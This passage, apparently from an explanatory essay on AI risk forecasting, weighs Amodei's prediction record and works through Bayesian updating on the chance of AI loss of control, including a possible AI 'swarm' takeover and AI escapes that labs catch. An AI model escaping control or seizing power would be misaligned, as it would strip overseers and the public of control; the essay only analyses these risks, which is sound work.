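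Amodei's record is better on what AI will be able to do than on its effects. Early in 2025 he said AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Fortune (2026) found that this had largely come true at Anthropic, but noted that he had not always been right about AI's wider impact. His warning about the internet combines both kinds of claim. It covers March to September 2027, but he said only that a swarm *could* be capable of a takeover, so he would not be proved wrong if no takeover happens in that period.

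A decade without a severe loss of control would not settle the dispute over how likely one is. Suppose a reader equally trusts two forecasters, one who puts the chance at 1% per decade and another who puts it at 10%. The first expects a decade without such an event with 99% probability and the second with 90%, so after one the reader should still be only about 52% confident in the first. If the event does happen, confidence in the second should rise to about 91%, but the information will be much less useful by then.

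The separate premises are easier to test than the total, because evidence about them arrives every few months. If the July incident persuaded a reader who began with the middle set of estimates to raise premise 3 from 0.4 to 0.7, their total would rise from 6% to 10.5%. A year in which labs caught every escape within minutes would be a reason to lower that total again. Premise 4 has had no comparable test.
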